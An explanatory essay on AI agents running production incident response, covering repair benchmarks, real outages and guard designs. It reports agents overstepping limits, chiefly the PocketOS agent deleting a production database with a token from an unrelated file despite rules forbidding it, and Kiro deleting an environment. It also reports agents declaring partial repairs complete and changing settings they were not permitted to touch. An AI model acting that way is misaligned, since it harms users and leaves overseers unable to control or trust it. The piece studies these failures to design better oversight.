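Repairing a failure takes more than knowing which service has failed. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) recorded the logs, measurements and system state from 302 faults they injected into a demonstration web shop. They asked five language models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a remedy.

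With retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, the models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. They had only six services to choose from, so this was fairly easy. Their remedies were valid in 36.8% to 60.3% of incidents. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its remedy was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

A model can, for example, correctly identify that a DNS fault is preventing the shopping-cart service from finding another service it needs, but then propose restarting a service, which doesn't repair the lookup. A restart also doesn't help when a bad routing rule makes requests fail, because the remedy is to roll back the rule.

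The researchers also tried a fixed table that assigns one remedy to each type of fault. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the table chose a valid remedy in 59.9% of incidents. It could not do better because the right remedy often depends on details that the diagnosis leaves out, such as which limit to raise. A model can in principle find those details in the logs, but the best model chose a valid remedy in only 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly.

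This test was harsher than SREGym in that the models mostly chose a remedy from recorded data and could not watch the result and try again. A remedy also counted as valid only if it was on the researchers' list, so some workable alternatives may have counted as wrong. SREGym's agents could experiment on a live system, and they repaired at least two thirds of the failures they had diagnosed correctly. Retrying seems to close part of the gap between diagnosis and repair, though in production each retry is another change to a system that people are using.

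### Ninety minutes of overlapping faults

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a system in which faults keep arriving. Each run injects about sixty faults at an increasing rate over an hour, then continues for another half hour without new ones. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven. The benchmark normally removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

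Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives the full history of alerts, and it has 110 seconds to investigate, report and act. It can keep notes between turns. The researchers tested ten methods on three applications. Nine used a language model, and each of these ran once with Kimi K2.5 and once with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The score follows each fault through three steps. The agent correlates a fault if it reports an incident containing at least one of that fault's alerts, and each incident can count for only one fault. It locates the fault by naming the responsible service and exactly what is wrong there, such as a setting or a piece of code. It repairs the fault if its own action restores the service before the benchmark removes the fault. The score out of 100 is

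100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

where *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the agent correlated, located and repaired the fault, and 0 if it did not. An agent therefore gets no credit for locating a fault it has not correlated, or for repairing one it has not located. The value of *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, which halves the score. No agent did.

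The researchers' agent Orbit, running on Kimi K2.5, correlated 76.8% of faults but located and repaired none. The score averages the three tasks, so Orbit received 76.8 ÷ 3 = 25.6. An agent can therefore earn about a quarter of the points without changing anything.

Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored highest, at 41.3. Keep-agent groups alerts with fixed rules and calls the model once per turn to diagnose and plan repairs. A scripted runbook with no language model came second, at 33.5, and beat 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model. It looks up each alert in a table and, for example, rolls back a service with a high error rate or restarts one that has crashed. The grading probably favoured the runbook somewhat, because the benchmark accepts only exact names for the cause, so a model that describes the right cause in other words gets no credit.

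The runbook itself repaired 2.4% of faults while they were active, the highest rate of any method. Only Keep-agent completed all three steps for any fault, once in a run of 57 faults with one model and twice in a run of 59 with the other. In an extra run with a different schedule of faults, another agent repaired 5.1%.

Two runs in which a release pointed to the wrong program image show how agents lost time. The remedy in both was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled the service back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. Claude Code also identified the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback only two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late.

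Many agents responded to the growing load by writing more reports. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, went from about 4 reports per turn to more than 35, but it still made few changes. Of the 46 actions it carried out, 44 targeted a service with an active fault that it never repaired. As in the tests by Qi and colleagues, it usually located the fault but chose the wrong remedy.

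Tian and colleagues also measured the effect on users by counting requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds and comparing the total with a run in which nobody intervened. The totals ranged from 77.4% to 150.5% of that baseline, so the worst method made the outages about 50% worse for users. These figures are noisy, and a difference of a few points from 100% means little. Orbit's results were 92.8% and 98.6% even though it changed nothing in any run, and another method's result with Kimi K2.5 was 124.3% although it took only five actions in three runs.

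The share of actions that targeted services unaffected by the incident was zero for several methods, 2.8% for the runbook, 21.7% for ReAct with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% for ReAct with GPT-5.6 Luna. The overall score does not penalise these actions, so an operator who chose an agent by score alone would miss them.

The 2.4% does not estimate how agents would do in an ordinary hour of production, because the researchers made the load deliberately heavy, kept spending below $8 per run and chose inexpensive models that stronger ones had already surpassed. The Kiro team's agent typically takes longer to complete one investigation than a fault in this test normally lasts. The researchers did not test human engineers, who might also have struggled with six faults at a time.

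ReAct did much better under a lighter load. When faults stayed active until the end of the run, it repaired half of them with five faults and 18% with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. Its alert correlation fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including how long each fault lasted, but it is plausible that overload affects an agent's repairs long before it affects its reports.

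### Newer models and knowing when to stop

In October 2026, Fu and colleagues published results for ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their benchmark, Incident-Arena, has 20 problems in three applications, one of which imitates the chat service Slack. An agent has one hour to make a repair. To pass, the repair must keep the service healthy under continued traffic and survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent must also leave protected data and unrelated settings alone.

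GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64.3% of attempts at its second-highest reasoning setting. Across all settings, it averaged 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. The problems and pass criteria differ from SREGym's, so these results can't measure progress since May. They show that single incidents remain difficult for some of the strongest models.

The agents often found the remedy but still failed the test. They typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of 2,967 attempts they eventually carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

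In about half of the remaining failures, the agent stopped too soon, declaring the incident over while a backlog was still draining or damage such as duplicate records remained. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often by spoiling its own work. In 38 cases it set a connection limit correctly and later raised it past the safe maximum.

Agents that left a complete repair alone passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the repair under load and then stop. This advice is sensible, but the comparison may exaggerate its value, because an agent is more likely to keep making changes if it detects a remaining problem.

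Longer reasoning helped only a little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

### What an average success rate leaves out

A success rate counts all failures equally. In 448 of the failed attempts in Incident-Arena, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, and in 261 of those the setting was in a different part of the system from the fault. Such a failure can be much worse for an operator than one in which the agent finds nothing and gives up.

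Suppose 100 incidents would each affect 1% of users for 30 minutes. An agent that ends 95 of them after five minutes prevents the equivalent of about 24 minutes of total outage (95 × 25 × 0.01). If one of its five mistakes takes the whole service down for an hour, users are worse off than they would be without the agent. An agent that ends only 70 incidents, also after five minutes each, but never makes one worse prevents about 18 minutes of outage and is the better choice.

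Benchmarks are too small to measure how often the worst mistakes happen. Running SREGym once with three attempts per problem gives 270 runs. An agent that caused no disasters in those runs could still cause them in up to about 1.1% of incidents, at a 95% confidence level and assuming independent runs. At a company with 1,000 incidents a day, that limit would mean about 11 disasters a day. Test clusters also have no worldwide traffic to disrupt, so a command that would be catastrophic in production may do little harm in a test.

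A fair test would compare models with the engineers who would otherwise do the work, since engineers make mistakes too. Few benchmarks include this comparison. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

The harm an agent's errors cause also depends on whether it detects them. An agent that repairs 60 out of 100 incidents and hands over the other 40 with a warning saves engineers a good deal of work. An agent that repairs 90 but reports success in all 100 leaves ten incidents unresolved with nobody working on them, and engineers have to check every case to find them.

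On problems with several faults, agents in Incident-Arena made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, and they declared the work complete in 549 (92%) of those. Fu and colleagues observed that agents tend to stop once the alert clears. Google's AI Operator also relies on the alert to decide whether to look for another remedy, so it could miss a fault that no longer triggers an alert.

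## Outages involving agents, and how people take over

Outsiders studying a real outage, unlike a benchmark, depend on what companies and their employees choose to disclose, and the accounts often conflict. It helps to ask separately what carried out the harmful action, what allowed it, and what would have prevented it.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in a region of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows what they spend on cloud services. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused the outage. According to GeekWire's summary of the story, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

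In an unusually sharp rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". According to the company, Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

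The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The newspaper's sources say that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon's statement does not deny this and mainly explains what allowed it to happen. Neither account makes clear whether anyone approved the deletion. An engineer may have approved it when Kiro asked, in which case the approval step failed as a safeguard, or may have switched off approval requests, which would have let Kiro proceed without one.

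Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The role would also have let a person delete the environment, but an engineer might be much less likely than an agent to delete a live environment in order to fix it. Nobody has published figures comparing how often engineers and agents do this.

A narrower role or a fixed rule against the deletion, similar to AWS Ops Agent's ban on deleting databases, would have prevented it. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards, so it evidently wanted to do more than correct the role.

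The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon. Almost nothing else about it is public. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports on the Cost Explorer outage, but they appear to be based on the newspaper's story and Amazon's reply, so they add little independent evidence.

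### Amazon's tighter controls in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by other news organisations. One document, written for a meeting about the incidents, at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. In another, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

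The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as a large experiment in bringing back human and procedural checks. Amazon denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Both accounts could be accurate if the extra checks apply to every change to a critical system, whether or not AI helped write it.

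It is harder to determine how much AI contributed. The phrase may have been deleted because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Amazon confirms that AI was involved in only one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, mocked the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice.

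The distinction matters for prevention. In this incident a person acted and the agent only advised, as at Google's L1, so reviewing AI-written code would not have caught the problem. Removing the outdated page might have prevented the bad advice. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how far a mistake can spread would have addressed that, even if a colleague had given the advice.

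### The database deleted in nine seconds

The best-documented case is smaller. It happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes in detail what followed.

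The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. A single command deleted the production database in nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

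Crane wrote this account before Railway recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) confirms that the data came back, apparently in full. PocketOS's customers therefore lost a good deal of work and had no access to their records for a weekend.

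Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's that the agent deleted the volume without being asked. The two accounts differ over the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete disks. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, though it had not made the choice obvious. Both may be right, because those tokens limit access to one project or environment, not to one kind of operation. A token that worked only in the staging environment would probably have prevented this deletion.

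A delay would also have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups. This is an especially good remedy because it does not depend on why the delete command was issued or whether an agent issued it.

Crane reports that the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and Crane published this as a confession. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model asked to explain an earlier command writes a plausible explanation that need not match the process that produced the command. The command and the token's permissions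 are stronger evidence.

### What the November 2026 outages do not establish

The companies in these three cases have acknowledged that an AI tool was involved, but the organizations affected by the outages of November 2026 have not. On 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day. The next day, a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had problems within the following week.

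The press soon connected the outages with AI, including in the headline of Mathis (2026), *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first said that officials considered the events unrelated, then repeated an unnamed adviser's belief that AI was behind them, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). The newspaper found no indication that AI was involved in any of the outages. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" that they were connected.

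The published causes are mostly conventional. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the servers through which users reach their email. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and demand in North America was at its peak. The servers stopped responding under the load, and the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft insisted AI was not the cause. The FAA blamed the replacement of old copper wire.

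AI may have contributed indirectly. AI tools now find software flaws so fast that operators have to install many more fixes, with less time to test each one. Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the disruptions to patching on a much larger scale. His explanation fits some cases better than others. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) traces Microsoft's defect to a network fix that the company had begun to install over the summer, but does not say that an AI-discovered flaw prompted the fix. Patching does not explain the disruption involving copper wire.

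Companies may not have found every cause or disclosed everything they found, so an agent could still turn out to have played a part. From what is known so far, though, the November outages are evidence about how quickly operators change their systems, not about how well agents run them.

### Whether agents should respond first

In August 2026, two engineers disagreed in public about what agents should do when an alert goes off. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that the practice of keeping engineers on call exists because human attention is scarce. Teams set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, so they ignore weak signals, such as slow requests becoming 3% slower. In Tane's view, an agent's attention is plentiful, so it could run thousands of checks, investigate every anomaly and close the false alarms with its reasons attached.

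Under Tane's proposal, the agent also fixes what it can, through existing automation or by proposing a code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. It pages a person only when it encounters a new problem. Tane thinks companies will need this because agents now write most code, so production changes faster than people can work out what broke. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on the idea.

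Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepting that agents will resolve many incidents. Under Ashby's law, a principle of control theory, a controller must be complex enough to match the range of states it has to handle. Hochstein argues that agents are complex enough to handle many kinds of failure, but that this complexity also makes them hard for people to predict. Hochstein cites OpenAI's description of agents exceeding their instructions in ways no colleague would, and expects more capable models to be even harder to predict.

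Hochstein therefore worries about an incident that is too hard for the agents, but which they try to fix anyway and make worse. The engineers who take over would then have to deal with the agents' changes as well as the original fault. The agents may also still be running and undoing the engineers' work.

Both writers expect a person to take over eventually. They disagree on whether the agent will call for help in time, which requires it to recognise that it can't solve the problem.

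Decent evidence supports the investigative half of Tane's proposal. Anthropic reports that in every recent incident in its build and release systems that had a situation report, Claude wrote the first one. In one incident, some tests had stopped running. Claude responded first, traced the problem to a feature that someone had switched on that morning, and found that it would be safe to switch off again. An engineer asked a colleague to switch it off. The colleague did, and three minutes after the request Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

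The evidence on whether agents recognise their limits is much less encouraging. In Incident-Arena, agents usually reported partial repairs as complete. The agent at PocketOS deleted a disk when it could have asked a person about the credentials. If the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro also chose a drastic solution without calling anyone.

Neither account includes the series of failed repairs or the struggle between agents and engineers that Hochstein describes. Abdelwahab says an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse, which would support Hochstein. But Abdelwahab gives no figures, and Railway has an interest in drawing attention to the agent rather than to its own deletion command. The public record so far supports the first step of Hochstein's prediction, that an agent will act when it should ask.

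Tane suggests that teams with doubts run a two-week trial in which they give an agent read-only access, let it investigate their noisiest alert, and count how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent did not. This is a safe way to begin and takes little effort, but it doesn't reliably show whether the agent can recognise a serious problem. If the alert goes off 200 times and 199 are false alarms, an agent that dismisses every one is right 99.5% of the time but misses the only real incident.

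An operator could make the call for help automatic, for instance after one failed repair or ten minutes without recovery, instead of relying on the agent's judgement. Engineers would receive some unnecessary calls, which Tane wants to avoid, but would arrive while there were still few changes to understand.

### The difficulty of taking over

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes why people struggle to take over from automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then gets less practice, yet has to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work. Operators also need time to work out what the plant is doing, and Bainbridge noted that some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for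 this reason. When an agent wakes an engineer in the middle of an outage, the engineer doesn't have that time before taking over.

Suppose ten engineers share 500 incidents a year, so each handles 50. If agents resolve 90% of the incidents, each engineer handles five a year, mostly the hard ones. A new engineer would then need ten years to handle as many incidents as a colleague used to handle in one.

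Recent experiments suggest that the loss of skill is real, though none of them tested engineers during outages. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The assistant saved little time. The experiment covered a single session, so it measured how much people learned, not whether experts forget.

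Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of growth) fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

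A related weakness of approval is that people who nearly always agree may stop checking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. This doesn't show whether they were careless, since most of the requests may have been sensible. But if 99 proposals in 100 are right, an engineer who approves them all unread will also be right 99 times in 100, and may not notice for months that reading them would have made a difference.

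Careful reading does not always catch an agent's mistakes either. The engineer usually sees the agent's summary of the evidence, and if the agent has misread a graph, the summary will contain the same mistake. To catch it, the engineer has to look at the original data, which takes much of the time the agent was meant to save. The peer review that Amazon introduced after the Cost Explorer outage could also miss such mistakes if the second reviewer reads only what the first one read.

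People also have to stop the agent before they can take over. Suppose an engineer moves traffic out of a region because its database is corrupting orders. An agent still working on the incident finds that the region's servers respond normally but receive no traffic, so it sends the traffic back. A Kubernetes controller can also undo a manual change, but engineers can look up the rule it follows.

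During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers could stop the automatic failover by switching off a single function. An agent may have commands in progress in several systems, so an emergency stop has to cancel those commands and withdraw the agent's credentials. Engineers then need a complete chronological record of the agent's changes to distinguish their effects from the original fault. Even a good emergency stop would not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody can react to a single unexpected command within nine seconds.

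Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google, by contrast, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that do not scale. This is persuasive for some skills. Few programmers today need to write machine code, and if a service produces more logs than a team could ever read, practice in reading them by hand does not prepare anyone for the next outage.

This argument is less persuasive for the skills people need when an agent is wrong or unavailable, such as judging whether a proposed repair fits the evidence or rolling back a release by hand. Google relies on engineers' ability to judge repairs whenever AI Operator asks one of them to approve a critical action. Operators could let log-reading skills lapse and rehearse the others in drills with the agent switched off. They could also slip a few wrong proposals into a drill and count how many the engineers reject, which would measure the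 quality of approvals far better than the approval rate does.

### When the agent depends on what has failed

In some outages, people have to take over because the agent has stopped working. An agent needs a network to reach the machines, a login system to prove what it is allowed to do, monitoring data to investigate, and a service that runs the language model. If one of these fails, the agent may be unable to repair it, a problem engineers call a circular dependency. At Anthropic, for example, Palcuie uses Claude to investigate outages of Claude.

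Facebook lost its recovery tools in this way on 4 October 2021, though no language model was involved. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it. Facebook's DNS servers were set to take themselves offline if they could not reach the data centres, which makes sense when one server has a bad connection. This time they all went offline, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

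Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely, because the normal network and the separate one for emergencies were both down. Without DNS, many of their internal tools did not work either. The company had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. Even then they could not restore everything at once, because a sudden surge of traffic and power use might have caused new failures. Facebook had never practised losing the backbone, but it had long practised recovering from the loss of a whole data centre, and its engineers credited those drills with helping them restore services safely.

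An agent running on Facebook's network could have worked out the cause within a minute and still been unable to do anything about it. The operator could not have seen this from the agent's average availability. If an agent needs four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are available about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996), which leaves roughly 35 hours a year without the agent. This downtime matters more if it falls during the largest outages, when the operator most needs the agent.

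A partial failure may be more dangerous than a complete one, because the agent keeps working with less information. If the monitoring system stops sending data from one region, a graph may show zero requests there. An agent that mistakes this for a loss of traffic could move users away from a healthy region. A large outage at a cloud provider might also cause thousands of companies' agents to query the same few model services at once, slowing those services down.

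Operators can reduce the dependence by running the agent on another provider's systems and keeping a second model as a backup. The login system is harder to work around. To act while it is down, the agent needs credentials that work without it, and these are necessarily powerful and long-lived. The PocketOS agent found such a token in an unrelated file. It is safer to keep emergency credentials where only people can get them, with a runbook that doesn't need the network, but then recovery depends on engineers who have practised it.

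## Deterministic checks between a model and production

A guard is a deterministic check that an action must pass before it reaches production. A guard could have rejected the command that deleted PocketOS's database. PocketOS's written instructions to its agent were not a guard, because only the model enforced them.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 2001, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller can override a complex one that nobody has managed to verify. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

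Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or removing items, and then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct however the fast program works.

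A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. A Simplex system therefore checks only whether the aircraft would still be stable after carrying out the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, a design with more than 25 years of use. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

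The arrangement works only if faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part. For an agent, this means the guard needs its own credentials and has to run where the agent can't edit its rules. AWS bars its operations agent from changing its own permission boundaries, which serves this purpose.

Simplex doesn't transfer perfectly to cloud services. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller need not do everything the advanced one does, as long as it can maintain or restore safety. A failing online service often has no such controller. If a guard rejects a repair, the usual fallback is to leave the system alone and call an engineer while the outage continues. Engineers can calculate when an aircraft becomes unstable, but they have no comparable description of a large service's safe states. *Operational Hallucination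 and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting such safety concepts to language models as an open question.

### A request on its way through Actus

Google first built guards against its own engineers' mistakes. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes an engineer who wants to shut down a service in a cluster without users but mistypes the cluster's name and shuts it down in a production cluster. Google sends risky commands through a program called Tool Proxy, which logs each command, checks whether the engineer may run it, and waits for a colleague's approval if the command is sensitive before running it. Google estimates that its wider project, which requires every production change to be automated, checked by software or made through an audited emergency route, could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

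Actus does a similar job for agents. Suppose AI Operator finds that one cell, a group of machines that receives traffic as a unit, is returning errors, and it wants to drain the cell. It can't run a drain script itself. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the route its request takes instead:

1. Actus offers the agent a registry of permitted tools, filtered for the situation. Draining traffic is one of them.
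2. The agent states what it wants to do, and Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents act on to support this.
4. Actus checks that the action addresses an open incident.
5. It checks for other actions already in progress.
6. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus withdraws the agent's authority to act alone on this request and asks an engineer to approve it.
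7. After the drain starts, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to find out whether the mitigation succeeded.

The risk of an action depends on circumstances such as other incidents, releases in progress and the time of day. Draining a cell may be harmless at night and dangerous at the region's busiest hour. Google also wants the underlying tools to be safe whoever calls them, so a drain has to pass a check for spare capacity and a global rate limit even if a person requested it.

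Agents have their own rate limits, and circuit breakers cut off an agent caught in a loop. For example, a limit of one drain every ten minutes leaves time to detect damage before the next drain. But an agent draining five cells in a flooded building could not start the last drain until 40 minutes after the first.

Engineers can stop the agents with what Google calls the "Red Button", which can pause every agent's actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke the permission to act without approval everywhere at once. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* advises engineers to identify such a button before they make any risky change. Google once narrowly escaped a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread. However, pausing a change halfway may leave some machines with new settings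 and others with old ones.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Actus calculates risk, or say how often it has blocked a request or sent one to an engineer. The design is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how many bad actions it stops. The 13% estimate concerns older controls that Google built mainly for people.

A check that every change must pass can itself cause problems. Google warns that its proxies can be a single point of failure and that their access rules can contain errors, so engineers keep an emergency route around them. If an agent can also use that route, it can bypass the check.

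### Three agents and ten cells

Checking for other actions in progress matters because actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. For example, if a service runs in ten equal cells, each at 70% load, draining *k* of them raises the load on each remaining cell to 700 ÷ (10 − *k*) percent.

| Cells drained | Cells left | Load on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70% |
| 1 | 9 | 77.8% |
| 2 | 8 | 87.5% |
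| 3 | 7 | 100% |

Suppose the guard approves a drain only if the remaining cells stay at or below 80%. One drain would stay within that limit, but a second would exceed it.

Now three agents respond to three alerts, and each sends a request to drain a different cell. The load figures update once a minute, and all three requests arrive between updates. Each time, the guard reads ten cells at 70%, calculates that the other nine would run at 77.8%, and approves. The seven remaining cells then run at 100%. If demand rises by 3%, they can't keep up, and users' retries may keep them overloaded after demand falls again. The guard applied its rule correctly each time, but its reading was out of date after the first drain, much like the stale check in AWS's DNS outage.

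A lock prevents this by letting only one request at a time be checked and carried out. When the guard checks the second agent's request, it finds nine cells at 77.8%, calculates that removing another would leave eight at 87.5%, and refuses. This works only if the guard gets a fresh reading. If the monitoring system still shows ten cells at 70%, all three agents' requests pass, one after another.

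A shared limit is therefore safer. The guard keeps its own count of drained cells, with a maximum of one, and raises the count in the same step as it approves a drain. The first request raises the count from zero to one, and the guard rejects the other two whatever the graphs show. If the guard read the count and wrote it back in separate steps, it could again approve two requests at once. When Khan tested four agents writing to one shared entry without such protection, they silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. If the guard runs as several copies, the count belongs in a consensus store such as etcd, so that every copy uses the same number.

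The lock should cover only the final check and the action, not the agent's whole investigation. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten workloads in which they competed for the same resources. When each agent held conventional locks until it finished its task, there were 0.81 deadlocks per trial, with agents waiting for each other's locks, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as if they had worked one after another. Without coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly. According to *Position* (2026), conventional locks suit agents poorly because a database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds to minutes.

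Locking the objects that agents change doesn't prevent every conflict. In one of Lyu and colleagues' cases, two agents conflicted without ever changing the same object. The first had to repair every service running a faulty program image, while the second had to prepare a canary of one of those services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the canary existed, and the second copied the faulty image before the first had repaired it. Both reported success, but the cluster was left with a faulty canary ready to receive user traffic.

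CoAgent handles such cases by telling an agent when another agent has changed something it relied on. The agent then judges whether its plan still holds and redoes only the affected steps. This made the work 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, with nearly the same accuracy. In 5% of trials, though, a cheap model misjudged whether a change was relevant. That error rate may be acceptable for tasks whose conflicts nobody can list in advance, but there is no reason to accept it for drains, where a simple count is enough.

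### Undoing a repair that made things worse

Stratus, the research agent that retries failed repairs, has a guard that acts after a repair as well as before it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, give each state of the system a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Stratus records the state of the system before a repair, then runs up to 20 commands. It keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes all of it.

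Chen and colleagues call the resulting property "Transactional No-Regression." In their proof, reading logs doesn't change the severity, a repair that Stratus keeps can't have raised it, and undoing a repair returns it to its earlier value. The severity after each completed or undone repair is therefore never above its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly.

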